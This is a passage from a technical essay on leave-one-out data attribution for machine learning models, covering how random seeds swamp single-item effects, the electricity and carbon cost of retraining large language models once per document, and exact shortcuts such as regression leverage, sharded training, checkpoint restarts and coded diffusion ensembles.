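n × R × C = (2z²σ²/k²) × n³ × C

Suppose the effect is 0.0001 in a dataset of 10,000 items. In a dataset of a million items, it would be 0.000001, and detecting it would take 800 million repeats instead of 80,000. Scoring every item would take a million times as many runs as for the smaller dataset. The compute per run, C, also grows with n, so total compute rises as n⁴ for a model of fixed size that reads each item once.

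This assumes that σ stays the same as the dataset grows and that the items are typical, with content that overlaps with much of the rest. For such items a 1/n decline is plausible, and researchers have observed that single images stop mattering as image datasets grow, as a later section describes. But an item's effect depends mainly on how many similar items there are. If a phone number appears in one document out of a billion and the model has memorised it, removing that document can greatly change the model's loss on the number. The other documents do not dilute the effect because none of them contains the number. The same holds for small groups, such as the four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data.

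The cubic growth therefore applies to computing a complete and accurate table of scores. Finding the few items with very large effects takes much less compute. With σ = 0.01, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of 0.014, so one removal run per item would reliably reveal effects of about 0.1 or more. This reduces the total compute to n × C again. One run per item may be enough for explaining a single strange output, but not for a scheme that pays every author, because most of the scores would be almost entirely noise.

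### What repeated retraining has shown

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) carried out the full leave-one-out calculation on small problems to check whether repeating it gave the same answer. They trained a simple image classifier on 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, and another on about 800 handwritten As and Bs from the CoMNIST dataset. They measured the influence of every training image on each of 200 test images, then repeated the calculation from different starting weights.

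The two sets of scores were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.037 for the digits and 0.004 for the letters. For the digits, 19 per cent of the images in the top tenth of one set were also in the top tenth of the other. For the letters, the overlap was 12 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. Changing only the order of the data had much the same effect.

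Averaging helped less than one might hope. K and Søgaard averaged the scores over two separate sets of 20 models and compared the averages. This implies about 40,000 training runs for the digits. The rank correlation rose from 0.050 to 0.130 for the digits and stayed at zero for the letters. If every test image had the same mixture of signal and noise, averaging 20 runs should have raised 0.050 to about 0.5. Perhaps only a few test images had any measurable influences, or a few runs with unusually large changes in loss dominated the averages. In either case, the formula for R, which assumes well-behaved noise, would be too optimistic for many queries.

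Mlodozeniec and colleagues used many more seeds. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on the public UCI Concrete dataset to predict the strength of concrete from eight measurements, such as its age and cement content. They removed single examples, retrained, and compared the network's output on one query with a prediction from unrolled differentiation. This method follows the training run step by step and calculates how the final weights would change if one example counted for slightly less.

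Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero for individual runs. The correlation rose as they averaged the results for each removed example over more seeds, and it approached 90 per cent with hundreds of seeds. The retrained and original models had independent seeds, so the experiment did not depend on matching seeds.

Both results are consistent with real effects that are much smaller than the differences between seeds. Let τ be the spread of the true effects across examples and σ the spread between seeds. If the predictions were perfect, their correlation with averages over R runs would be τ/√(τ² + σ²/R). A correlation of 0.9 at 300 seeds then implies that τ is only about an eighth of σ, and the same formula gives a correlation of 0.12 for a single run.

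*LoRIF* extended this approach to a language model by training GPT2-small 2,550 times, with 50 seeds for each of 50 removals. To reduce noise, the full run and the removal runs for each seed shared their starting weights, data order and batches. Dropout was off, and the software used deterministic algorithms. The program deleted each removed sequence from its batch of eight, leaving seven, so that later batches did not shift.

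*LoRIF*'s estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects, against 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method of the same type. A correlation of 0.397 is far better than chance but leaves a large gap to perfect agreement. The paper does not report how much the measured effects varied between seeds, so it is hard to know how much of that gap comes from poor estimates and how much from noise that remained even with 50 seeds. Its confidence intervals, about ±0.012, come from resampling the queries and do not cover variation between seeds. One could estimate the noise without further training by splitting the 50 seeds in half and correlating the measured effects from the two halves.

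Faster estimates of influence can also change from run to run. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on MNIST digits in two data orders that differed only in the positions of the first two images of one class. Popular estimates gave one of these images a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

They responded by defining influence in terms of a statistical test. Someone removes an item with probability one half, trains a model, and shows you only the loss on a query. The easier it is to guess whether the item was in the data, the more influential the item is. If the losses with and without the item follow two bell curves of equal width, the influence score is the distance between their centres divided by that width, or δ/σ in the notation used here. In the worked example above, the score is 0.01, and the best possible guess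 would be right 50.2 per cent of the time.

Panda and colleagues acknowledge that measuring this score directly takes hundreds of retrainings with and without the item. Their method, f-INE, instead collects gradients at many points within one run and treats these as the repeated measurements. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on instructions that included 50 biased ones about Joe Biden. The fifth of the data that f-INE scored highest contained more than 60 per cent of the biased instructions, compared with 44 per cent for LESS, an established method. Across three seeds, f-INE's scores also varied 64 per cent less, relative to their size, than those of LESS.

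Scores can be stable without being accurate. For example, a method that always gave every item the same score would be perfectly stable. Repeated measurements within one run also share its starting weights and data order, so they can't fully replace independent runs.

### Whether shared seeds cancel the noise

An obvious objection to the figure of 80,000 is that nobody has to use independent seeds. If the run with the item and the run without it start from the same weights and see the same batches, much of the random variation should affect both equally and disappear when one subtracts. Let ρ be the correlation between the two losses across seeds. The variance of their difference is then 2(1 − ρ)σ², and the number of paired seeds needed is

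R ≈ 2(1 − ρ)z²σ²/δ²

The table gives the result for σ = 0.01 and z = 2.

| Effect on the loss | Independent seeds | Shared seeds, ρ = 0.9 | Shared seeds, ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 800 | 80 | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 8,000 | 800 |
| 0.00001 | 8 million | 800,000 | 80,000 |

A correlation of 0.99 would reduce the computation by a factor of 100. One pair of runs would be enough for an effect of 0.0001 only if the correlation exceeded 0.99998.

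The two runs begin to differ slightly when training reaches the item that one of them leaves out. If later steps mostly shrink this difference, the runs stay close and the correlation ρ remains high. This is likely when training is short, the learning rate is low, fine-tuning starts from a good model and changes its weights only a little, or the item appears near the end. If later steps amplify the difference, the runs can end up almost as far apart as two runs with different seeds, and pairing helps little. This risk is greatest in long training from random weights. Different rounding in the two runs can also drive them apart, so paired experiments use deterministic arithmetic.

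Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that if training converges to a local minimum, the response to a slight change in an item's weight stabilizes, except in directions where the loss is flat. They argue that the response diverges if training converges to a saddle. Their proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks in a particular way and that training continues indefinitely, so it offers limited reassurance about a language model that is trained on its data only once and stops well short of a minimum.

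In their experiments on digits and letters, K and Søgaard used the same starting weights for each pair of runs, with and without the image. The resulting scores still barely correlated from one seed to another, so pairing had not removed enough of the noise. Neither they nor *LoRIF* reports ρ, but anyone planning such an experiment could estimate it from a few dozen paired runs before doing the rest.

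The difference within a matched pair is the trajectory-specific influence for that seed, so the remaining noise, 2(1 − ρ)σ², is the variance of trajectory-specific influence across seeds. Pairing therefore makes it possible to measure expected influence with few seeds only if the item has nearly the same effect in every run. When its effect depends heavily on the run, better experimental technique can't remove the variation, and only more seeds will give a reliable average.

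### Whether leave-one-out is the right standard

K and Søgaard argued from their results that if leave-one-out scores change completely with the seed, they are not a gold standard for judging faster methods, and a method's low agreement with them is weak evidence about its quality. They added that removing a training item changes every later state of the model, so the final difference in loss also reflects how the remaining items affect the changed model.

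They proposed a different test, in which they added a small mark to 100 images of the digit 0 and relabelled them as 1, so that the model learned to read any marked zero as a one. A good method should then rank the marked training images as the most influential for marked test images. With scores averaged over 20 models, all the methods they compared passed on the digits, but several failed on the letters. Representer point selection was one of those that failed, although its scores for the letters had a rank correlation of about 0.9 between different starting weights. Because all 100 marked images train the model to make the same error, though, the test gives little evidence about whether a method can measure the effect of one ordinary image.

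Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". In their view, each training run draws one model from a distribution of possible models that depends on the dataset. Removing an item shifts this distribution slightly, and an attribution method should predict that shift, not the result of a single retraining. On this account, K and Søgaard's 20 models were too few, and the concrete experiment shows that a signal can emerge with hundreds.

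The reply is convincing about the definition. K and Søgaard also recommend averaging over models, so both sides reject a single retraining as the standard. The objection about later states is weaker, because someone who asks what would have happened without a document wants those later changes included. But the standard in the reply requires far more computation. A test that needs hundreds of seeds for a network with about 34,000 weights is infeasible for a large language model, even for a few dozen removals.

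When the target is a distribution, researchers must also choose which change in it to measure. In a simple curve-fitting example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one data point whose removal shifted the average prediction most, and another whose removal shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. They also ranked random groups of training data by their effect on the average and by their effect on the variance. For an MNIST classifier, only 11 per cent of the groups in the top tenth by one measure were also in the top tenth by the other.

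Changes in the variance of the losses are harder to detect than shifts in their average. If the losses are normally distributed, detecting a fractional change f in their variance takes about 4z²/f² runs per condition. At z = 2, a 1% change takes 160,000 runs per condition, twice as many as a shift in the average of 1% of σ.

The number of retraining runs needed depends on the question. A publisher who wants to know how an article affected one released model needs only one retraining without the article, provided the developer can reproduce the original run exactly. A developer choosing data for the next model will train it with a different seed, so they need the expected influence, which takes repeated runs to estimate.

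## The energy a full calculation would use

A training run's electricity use is proportional to its chip-hours, so repeating the run for every training item multiplies the energy as well as the price. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn of the climate effect without giving a figure, but one can estimate it from what developers have published about single runs.

### From chip-hours to carbon dioxide

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, convert a run into energy and emissions with two formulas:

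energy in kWh = chip-hours × average watts per chip × PUE ÷ 1,000

emissions in tonnes = energy in kWh × kilograms of CO2 per kWh ÷ 1,000

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.1, cooling and power conversion add 10 per cent to the energy the computing equipment uses. The average for American data centres in 2020 was 1.59, compared with 1.11 for a Google centre in Iowa. The carbon intensity of the grid varies much more. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026) gives averages for 2025 of 435 grams of CO2 per kWh worldwide, 170 in the European Union and 695 in India.

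*Apertus* (2025) gives enough detail to estimate the energy used to train Apertus-70B. It puts the main run at about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures and downtime. With those included, the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. At an assumed 560 watts per module (a GPU and its attached processor), that is 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 5 million kWh, before cooling. The Swiss computing centre runs on hydropower, so the run emitted almost no carbon dioxide. On a grid of average carbon intensity, it would have emitted about 2,200 tonnes.

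For the successor model, released in October, the developers continued training the existing models instead of starting again. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) estimates that the roughly 2 million GPU-hours they logged used 1.1 GWh. This is less than a quarter of the whole project's allocation of 9 million GPU-hours, or about 5 GWh.

### What single runs have used

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips at 700 watts, which comes to 21.6 GWh. The card describes the wattage as adjusted for the data centre's efficiency, but 700 watts is the chip's maximum power, so the 21.6 GWh total probably leaves out cooling and the rest of the server.

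Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 used 310 GWh. It started from 246 million H100-hours at 700 watts and multiplied by 2.03 for other hardware such as network switches, by 1.2 for PUE, and by 0.75 because chips in training draw about three quarters of their peak power on average. Epoch AI estimated every factor from outside xAI, whose public statements about the run are vague, and the uncertainty is large. The earlier table's estimate of 560 million GPU-hours assumed 25 per cent utilisation, whereas 246 million would require 57 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak, or some faster 8-bit arithmetic. The lower figure would also reduce the cost of the run to about $490 million.

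| Model | Chip-hours | Electricity | What the figure covers | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.6 million | 1.3 GWh | Servers and cooling | 552 tonnes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 30.8 million | 21.6 GWh | Chips at maximum power | 8,930 tonnes |
| Apertus-70B (2025) | 8.8 million | 5 GWh | Computing modules | Almost none |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 246 million | 310 GWh | Servers and cooling | 154,000 tonnes |

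The GPT-3 row comes from Patterson and colleagues, who had the power measurements from OpenAI. When a developer publishes nothing, estimates can differ widely. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites 7.2 GWh for GPT-4. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) assumes 57 million hours on A100 chips for the same model. At the chip's maximum of 400 watts, that would be 23 GWh before any overhead. The paper also finds that making the hardware accounts for 20 per cent of GPT-4's carbon footprint, and the two formulas above omit those emissions.

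Based on Epoch AI's factors, a data centre draws 1,280 watts in total for each H100. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 405B took about 39 GWh, roughly what four wind turbines produce in a year. Measuring one document's influence by retraining the model without it would take about another 39 GWh, which is less than 0.01% of the electricity that data centres used in 2025.

### The total for every document

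Retraining Llama 3.1 405B once for each of its 15.6 billion documents, at 21.6 GWh per run, would take about 340 million terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kWh. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts the world's electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh. At that rate, the calculation would use as much electricity as the world consumes in almost 12,000 years, or more than 21,000 years if servers and cooling are included.

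Data centres use much less electricity than that. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their use at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a newer projection of roughly 1,000 TWh. At 1,000 TWh a year, powering the chips alone would take 340,000 years. The Energy Institute counts data-centre use differently and arrives at 788 TWh, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, but the difference is too small to matter here.

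Emissions are a poor measure for a calculation this large. Meta reports that its run emitted 8,930 tonnes, based on the carbon intensity of the local grid, or zero after deducting the clean electricity it buys under contract. Multiplying by 15.6 billion raises the first figure to about 140 trillion tonnes, some forty times all the carbon dioxide now in the atmosphere, and leaves the second at zero. Neither result is meaningful, because nobody could burn that much fuel or contract for that much clean power.

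### Where energy stops mattering

For small models, the same arithmetic gives amounts of energy comparable to what households use. The table applies 1,280 watts per GPU and the world's average carbon intensity to cases from the earlier price table, again with one training run per item.

| Model and training data | Electricity for all items | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on 5,000 sequences | 41 kWh | 18 kg |
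| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 59 kWh | 26 kg |
| 7 billion parameters, LoRA fine-tuning | 0.7 GWh | 290 tonnes |
| GPT-2 small from scratch, 1 billion tokens | 1.1 GWh | 470 tonnes |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 3.5 TWh | 1.5 million tonnes |
| 7 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 2.2 million TWh | 950 billion tonnes |

The full calculation for the image classifier fits on one machine and uses about as much electricity as driving an electric car 300 kilometres. If random variation made 80,000 repeats necessary, as in the previous section's example, the calculation would use 4.7 GWh, nearly as much as training Apertus-70B.

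Energy is rarely the main obstacle, because it costs little compared with renting the chips. At 12 cents per kWh, the electricity for one GPU-hour costs about 15 cents, while renting the chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. A carbon price of $200 a tonne would add another 11 cents. All these costs rise in proportion to chip-hours, so a calculation that is affordable at rental prices remains affordable with the carbon price added.

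The climate objection is strongest for the model with a billion parameters. A large company could afford the calculation, which would emit a lot of carbon for a table of scores about a small model. The calculation would use 0.7 per cent of a year's data-centre electricity and emit as much as about 100,000 Americans do in a year.

### Whether more efficient chips would help

Chips do more work per unit of energy than they used to. Dividing energy by operations gives about 15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for GPT-3 in 2020 and, with servers and cooling included, 3.7 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but they suggest that the energy per operation halves about every two years. At that rate, it would take almost forty years for the energy needed for the full Llama calculation to fall to the 1,000 TWh that all data centres are projected to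 use in 2030.

The IEA reports a much faster improvement, in which the energy used per AI task falls at least tenfold a year. That figure describes the use of AI, where better software can do the same task with less computation. As with better training methods, most of this gain doesn't apply to leave-one-out retraining.

Far more efficient machines are physically possible. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the full calculation for Llama would need at least 470 TWh, about what the world's data centres used in 2025. The hardware that trained Llama used more than a million times as much energy per operation as this limit.

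The compute used to train the newest models is growing faster than chip efficiency. Epoch AI found that the power frontier training runs draw has grown 2.2-fold a year, more slowly than their compute, because chips have become more efficient and runs have become longer. A longer run spreads the same energy over more time, so the energy per run has grown more than 2.2-fold a year.

### Where the climate argument comes from

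Hammoudeh and Lowd cite *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) for their remark about the climate. The paper made the energy use of language models a public issue. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum trained several language models for up to a day each, recorded the power their processors drew, and scaled the results up to the full training times. They estimated that training BERT, a well-known model of the time, emitted about as much carbon as one passenger's flight across the United States.

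Strubell and colleagues' most famous estimate was for neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate designs to find a good one. A Google team had reported a search that took 979 million training steps. Strubell's team multiplied that number by the energy a full-size model uses per step and estimated that the search used 656,000 kWh and emitted 284 tonnes of CO2, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, including fuel.

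Patterson and colleagues, whose group included the people who had run the search, showed that the estimate was far too high. The number of steps was correct, but the search had used a smaller model than assumed, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and batches one-eighth the size. These differences alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Google's chips and data centre were also about five times less polluting than the average equipment Strubell and colleagues had assumed. The search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate. Newspapers had also reported the estimated emissions of the whole search as those of training one model.

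Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, had an interest in a lower number, but they also had the records, and their paper explains each correction. The mistake is easy to make because the original paper scattered the details of the smaller model across several parts. When someone multiplies an assumed energy use per run by a large number of runs, the total is wrong by the same factor as the assumption.

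The estimates for leave-one-out influence are products of the same kind, so they could be wrong in the same way. They are safer in one respect, because leave-one-out influence requires retraining the model in question, whereas an architecture search can use a small substitute model to find a good design. Even if 340 million TWh were 88 times too high, the calculation would still use all the world's electricity for more than 130 years. For the model with a billion parameters, however, an error of that size would reduce 3.5 TWh to about 40 GWh, the energy of a single Llama run, and the climate objection would be much weaker.

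### The energy people actually use

Retraining Llama 15.6 billion times would use 340 million TWh, which puts the calculation far out of reach. Because nobody will run it, it will not harm the climate. Researchers do use energy to retrain small models when they test their methods.

Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of a six-month project to develop one language-processing model and found 4,789 training jobs, which had taken 27 years of GPU time. Training the final model once cost about $5 in electricity. All the jobs together cost $9,870, or about 82,000 kWh at their price of 12 cents per kWh, and emitted about 36 tonnes of CO2.

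Tests of attribution methods can use much less energy. If each of *LoRIF*'s 2,550 runs took two minutes on an H100, the experiment used about 110 kWh. A thousand projects the size of the one Strubell and colleagues studied would use 82 GWh, about a quarter of the estimate for training Grok 4. Retraining Llama 3.1 405B once, to check the score of a single document, would use as much electricity as 480 such projects.

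## When the answer can be had exactly without retraining

Cook needed one regression instead of seventeen because least squares has a formula for the effect of removing any one data point. A few other types of model have a similar shortcut. Large neural networks don't, although their developers can skip part of each retraining run or design the model so that a data point affects only some of its parts.

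### One fit for every removal

Least-squares regression chooses the line that minimises the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the actual value minus the predicted one. The leverage of an item, h, is how far the line's prediction at that item moves when the item's own value rises by one. It depends only on the positions of the points. For a straight line through n points it is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

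where x̄ is the average position. Points far from the average have high leverage.

Suppose we remove an item with value y, fit the line to the remaining points, and find that it predicts p at the item's position. If we now put the item back with the value p instead of y, the best line stays where it is, since it already fits the other points as well as possible and passes exactly through the new one. A fit to all n points with y changed to p therefore predicts p. The original fit predicts ŷ. The two fits differ in a single value, which changed by p − y, so by the definition of leverage

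p − ŷ = h(p − y)

Let e = y − ŷ be the ordinary residual and r = y − p the residual from the line fitted without the item. The equation becomes e − r = −hr, which gives

r = e / (1 − h)

The points (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,5) show how this works. The best line through all four is y = 1.6x − 0.4.

| Point | Prediction | Residual e | Leverage h | Omitted-item residual e/(1 − h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
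| (0, 0) | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.33 |
| (1, 1) | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.29 |
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −1.14 |
| (3, 5) | 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.00 |

Refitting without the last point, (3,5), confirms that its omitted-item residual is 2, because the other three points lie exactly on y = x, which predicts 3 instead of 5. The point (2,2) fits worst in the full regression, but (3,5) has the largest omitted-item residual. Its high leverage pulls the full regression line towards it, which makes its ordinary residual smaller.

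The same quantities give the influence on any other query. At x = 4, the line fitted to all the points predicts 6, and the line fitted without (3,5) predicts 4. If the right answer is 4 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4 with the point and 0 without it. The leave-one-out influence is therefore −4, which means that including the point makes this prediction worse.

With a million items and 100 features, fitting the regression takes about 20 billion operations, and calculating every leverage takes about 20 billion more. A million separate fits would take 500,000 times as many operations as those two steps combined.

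The same formula works for ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients, with a slightly different leverage, as long as the penalty stays fixed. A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the few training items most similar to the query. Removing a training item changes the prediction only if it is one of those few, in which case the next most similar item replaces it.

### What the shortcut depends on

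Least squares has one optimum, so the order of the data and the starting point don't affect the result. Its closed-form solution is built from sums over the training items, so one can remove an item exactly by subtracting its share from each sum.

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, like Koh and Liang's digit classifier, has a single optimum but no closed-form solution, so each removal requires a new optimisation. Because there is only one optimum, that optimisation can start from the trained weights and reach the same result as training from scratch, usually in far fewer steps.

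Deep networks have neither property. Once an item changes the weights, it affects every later training step, so one can't subtract its effect from the finished model.

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain the difference by how an algorithm queries its data. If all the queries are fixed in advance, one can correct each answer for a missing item. Training a network is adaptive, because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. The exception they identify is models with a unique closed-form solution.

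### Locality and the number of distinct retrainings

The nearest-neighbour model has a third useful property, locality: only a few training items can affect the prediction for a given query. A support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, has a similar property. Only the items on or near the boundary, called support vectors, determine where it lies, so removing any other item does not move it. If 2,000 of 100,000 items are support vectors, 2,000 retrainings give all 100,000 leave-one-out scores, because the other 98,000 are zero.

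*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies locality to the Shapley value, which requires results for every subset of the training data. If a query depends on only ten items, there are 2^10 = 1,024 subsets to train on, however large the dataset is. Queries can also share subsets, so two queries with ten relevant items each, eight of them in common, need 1,024 + 1,024 − 256 = 1,792 training runs instead of 2,048. Yang and colleagues prove that any method that obtains its results by training needs at least one run for each distinct subset, and they give an algorithm that uses exactly that many.

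By the same reasoning, leave-one-out needs one removal run for each item that matters to at least one query. The number of runs can be far below n for a few queries, but it can rise towards n as the number of queries grows.

Locality is often only approximate. In a decision tree, a prediction depends directly on the training items in the same branch, but removing an item elsewhere can change how the tree splits. Yang and colleagues use one model trained on the full data to choose a fixed set of relevant items, and show that the error is at most half the combined strength of the interactions they ignore. For deep networks, they propose using the training items most similar to the query in the network's internal representation. Other items may still affect the prediction, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can be worse for "densely coupled architectures". They tested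 nearest-neighbour models, support vector machines, decision trees and networks for graph data, but no language models.

### Restarting a run just before the removed item

For an ordinary network, the only exact saving left is to skip the part of training before the removed item appears. With a fixed seed and data order, one can load a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, from just before that point and repeat the rest of the run without the item. This gives the trajectory-specific influence for that run. The earlier estimate of 250,000 years for Llama 3.1 405B already includes this saving.

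If training uses each item once, restarting from a checkpoint saved just before the omitted item halves the average compute per run. Little more can be saved, because two runs that omit different items share no computation after the first of those items appears in the training order. The total for all n items is n × C/2, where C is the compute for one full training run.

A few checkpoints are enough to get most of the benefit. With K checkpoints spaced evenly from the start of the run, the average share to repeat is

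(K + 1) / 2K

Ten checkpoints give 55 per cent and a hundred give 50.5 per cent. A checkpoint must include the optimiser's state as well as the weights. The widely used Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for each weight, so at four bytes per number a checkpoint takes 12 bytes per weight. That is 4.9 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B, or 49 terabytes for ten checkpoints, which is little storage for a company that can afford the training run.

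Scoring every item doesn't require an archive of checkpoints. Someone can pause the full run before each batch, start one removal run for each item in that batch, and then continue. This requires storing only the current state. Checkpoints are needed when someone chooses which items to remove after training.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested exact restarts on language models. The experiments continued training two existing Pythia models and recorded the data order, the random seed for each small batch, and the learning rate. For the larger model, with 2.8 billion parameters, this log took 4 megabytes and the starting checkpoint 11.1 gigabytes. A rerun without a random 5 per cent of the sequences matched a separate reference run in every bit of every parameter. The two runs shared most of their code, so the match would not reveal an error in that code.

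The reruns replaced each missing sequence with an empty one that had zero weight. On the smaller model, Abdullah X also tried removing the sequences from their batches, and repacking the remaining ones into new batches. Both alternatives produced different model weights, although all three methods used the same remaining data. "The model trained without this item" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify what happens to the item's place in its batch.

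Restarting saves much less when several items must be removed. The restart has to come before the earliest of them, so if m items are scattered at random through a single pass, the expected share of the run to repeat is about m/(m + 1). For an author with 20 documents in the training data, that is 95 per cent. Making several passes over the data also reduces the saving, because every item first appears during the first pass. With three passes, removing one item means repeating 83 per cent of the run on average.

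Abdullah X also points out that the method has to be in place before training begins, because nobody can reconstruct an unrecorded run afterwards. All the tests used a single GPU, and keeping the order of every addition fixed is much harder across the thousands of GPUs in a frontier run.

### Confining an item to one part of the model

Another approach is to change the model so that most of it is never trained on a given item. This approach comes from machine unlearning, the study of how to remove someone's data from a trained model. Unlearning became a practical concern when European law gave people a right to have their personal data erased.

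Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known method, SISA. It divides the data into S separate parts called shards, trains an independent model on each, and combines their predictions by voting or averaging. Removing an item requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it, which takes about C/S of compute. Each model trains on its shard in stages and is saved before each stage, so retraining can start partway through. The full leave-one-out calculation then takes at most n × C/S. With 20 shards, that is one-twentieth of the original compute, but it still requires one retraining per item.

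In tests, SISA with 20 shards was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. These figures understate the saving for leave-one-out because they cover 8 and 18 deletions respectively, which affect many shards, whereas leave-one-out puts each item back before removing the next and so affects only one shard at a time.

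More shards make each retraining faster. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports that going from 5 to 200 shards on the Covertype forest dataset cut the time to retrain one shard from 3.4 seconds to 0.026. At those speeds, retraining one shard for each of half a million items would take less than four hours instead of 20 days. Accuracy fell from 72.0 to 70.6 per cent.

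Accuracy drops more on harder tasks, because each model sees too little data. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Bourtoule and colleagues lost 19 percentage points of accuracy, though starting from a pretrained model reduced the loss. For language models, sharding also adds computation after training, because every query must go through all the shard models, as *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) notes. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, considers this conflict between computing requirements and scale unresolved.

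Sharding also changes the quantity one measures. Each item can affect only one model, so if the final prediction is an average over 20 models, the item's effect on the average is a twentieth of its effect on that model. With majority voting, most removals change no votes, so the prediction stays the same.

A coarser design gives the exact influence of whole datasets without retraining. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a language model with up to 37 billion parameters from a public model and seven additional modules. Each module is trained on one dataset, such as news, computer code or Reddit posts, alongside a frozen copy of the public model and without using the other six datasets. Removing a module therefore gives the model that would have existed without its dataset, unless the developers also used an optional step that adjusts all the modules together. The difference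 in loss with and without the module is the exact influence of that dataset. The design cannot give the influence of a single news article, and the public data used to train the base model cannot be removed.

### Diffusion ensembles

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, found a way to remove single images without retraining and without a separate module for each image. They used an ensemble of diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The ensemble's members are trained independently on overlapping parts of the data, and the ensemble averages their predictions at each step.

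A code determines which ensemble members train on which images. With four members, for example, each image gets a different four-digit codeword with exactly two ones, such as 1100 or 1010, and a member trains on the image only if its digit is one. There are six such codewords, so four members can handle up to six images. Switching off the first two members removes the image with codeword 1100, because the other two never trained on it. Every other image has a different codeword, also with two ones, so at least one of the remaining members trained on it.

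The number of codewords grows very quickly with their length, so the number of models to train grows only with the logarithm of n. With half the digits set to one, 22 models can cover 705,432 images.

In principle, 37 members would be enough for the 15.6 billion documents in the earlier example. Each would train on about half the text, so the ensemble would take as much compute as 18 ordinary training runs. For models the size of Llama 3.1 405B, this would cost between $1.2 billion and $2.3 billion instead of more than $1 quintillion. Nobody has built such an ensemble of language models. Answering a query would take 37 times as much computation as with a single model.

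A more serious limitation for leave-one-out is that removing an image's influence means switching off every member that saw it, which is half the ensemble. The remaining members never trained on the image, so the result is a true counterfactual, but the output may also change because of everything else the switched-off members had learned. In the example with 37 members, all 15.6 billion scores for a query would come from just 37 sets of predictions, so two unrelated documents with similar codewords would get similar scores. The method is therefore much better at showing that an output does not depend on an item than at measuring how much it does.

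Dai and Gifford used it mainly for the first purpose. They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public datasets, and 24 conventional diffusion models on the same data for comparison. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. The scores of an ensemble and its conventional counterpart rarely differed by much more than a factor of two. Ensembles did relatively worse on small datasets, where their images could be blurry, and better on large ones.

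For each generated image, they then removed each training item in turn, regenerated the image from the same random noise, and recorded the largest change. That change shrank as the training set grew, a pattern they call attribution decay. The pattern appeared whether they removed one image, all the photographs of one person, or all the works of one artist. For example, an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match in the data was a landscape by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works left the picture largely unchanged.

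Dai and Gifford also tested the decay with real leave-one-out retraining. They trained 1,282 conventional diffusion models on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, one for each full set and one for each removal, and again found smaller changes with the larger set. This check was needed because the ensemble itself could have caused the effect: members trained on more data may become more alike, so switching off half of them would matter less. The retraining results are good evidence that the decay is real, but only up to a thousand images.

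The effect of removing data shrinks as the dataset grows, and only partly because each item becomes a smaller share of the data. In an experiment that divided the digits into 96 groups and always removed one whole group, the removed share stayed the same, yet the changes still shrank as the dataset grew. A possible explanation is that large datasets contain the same features many times over, so the remaining images can replace whatever is missing.

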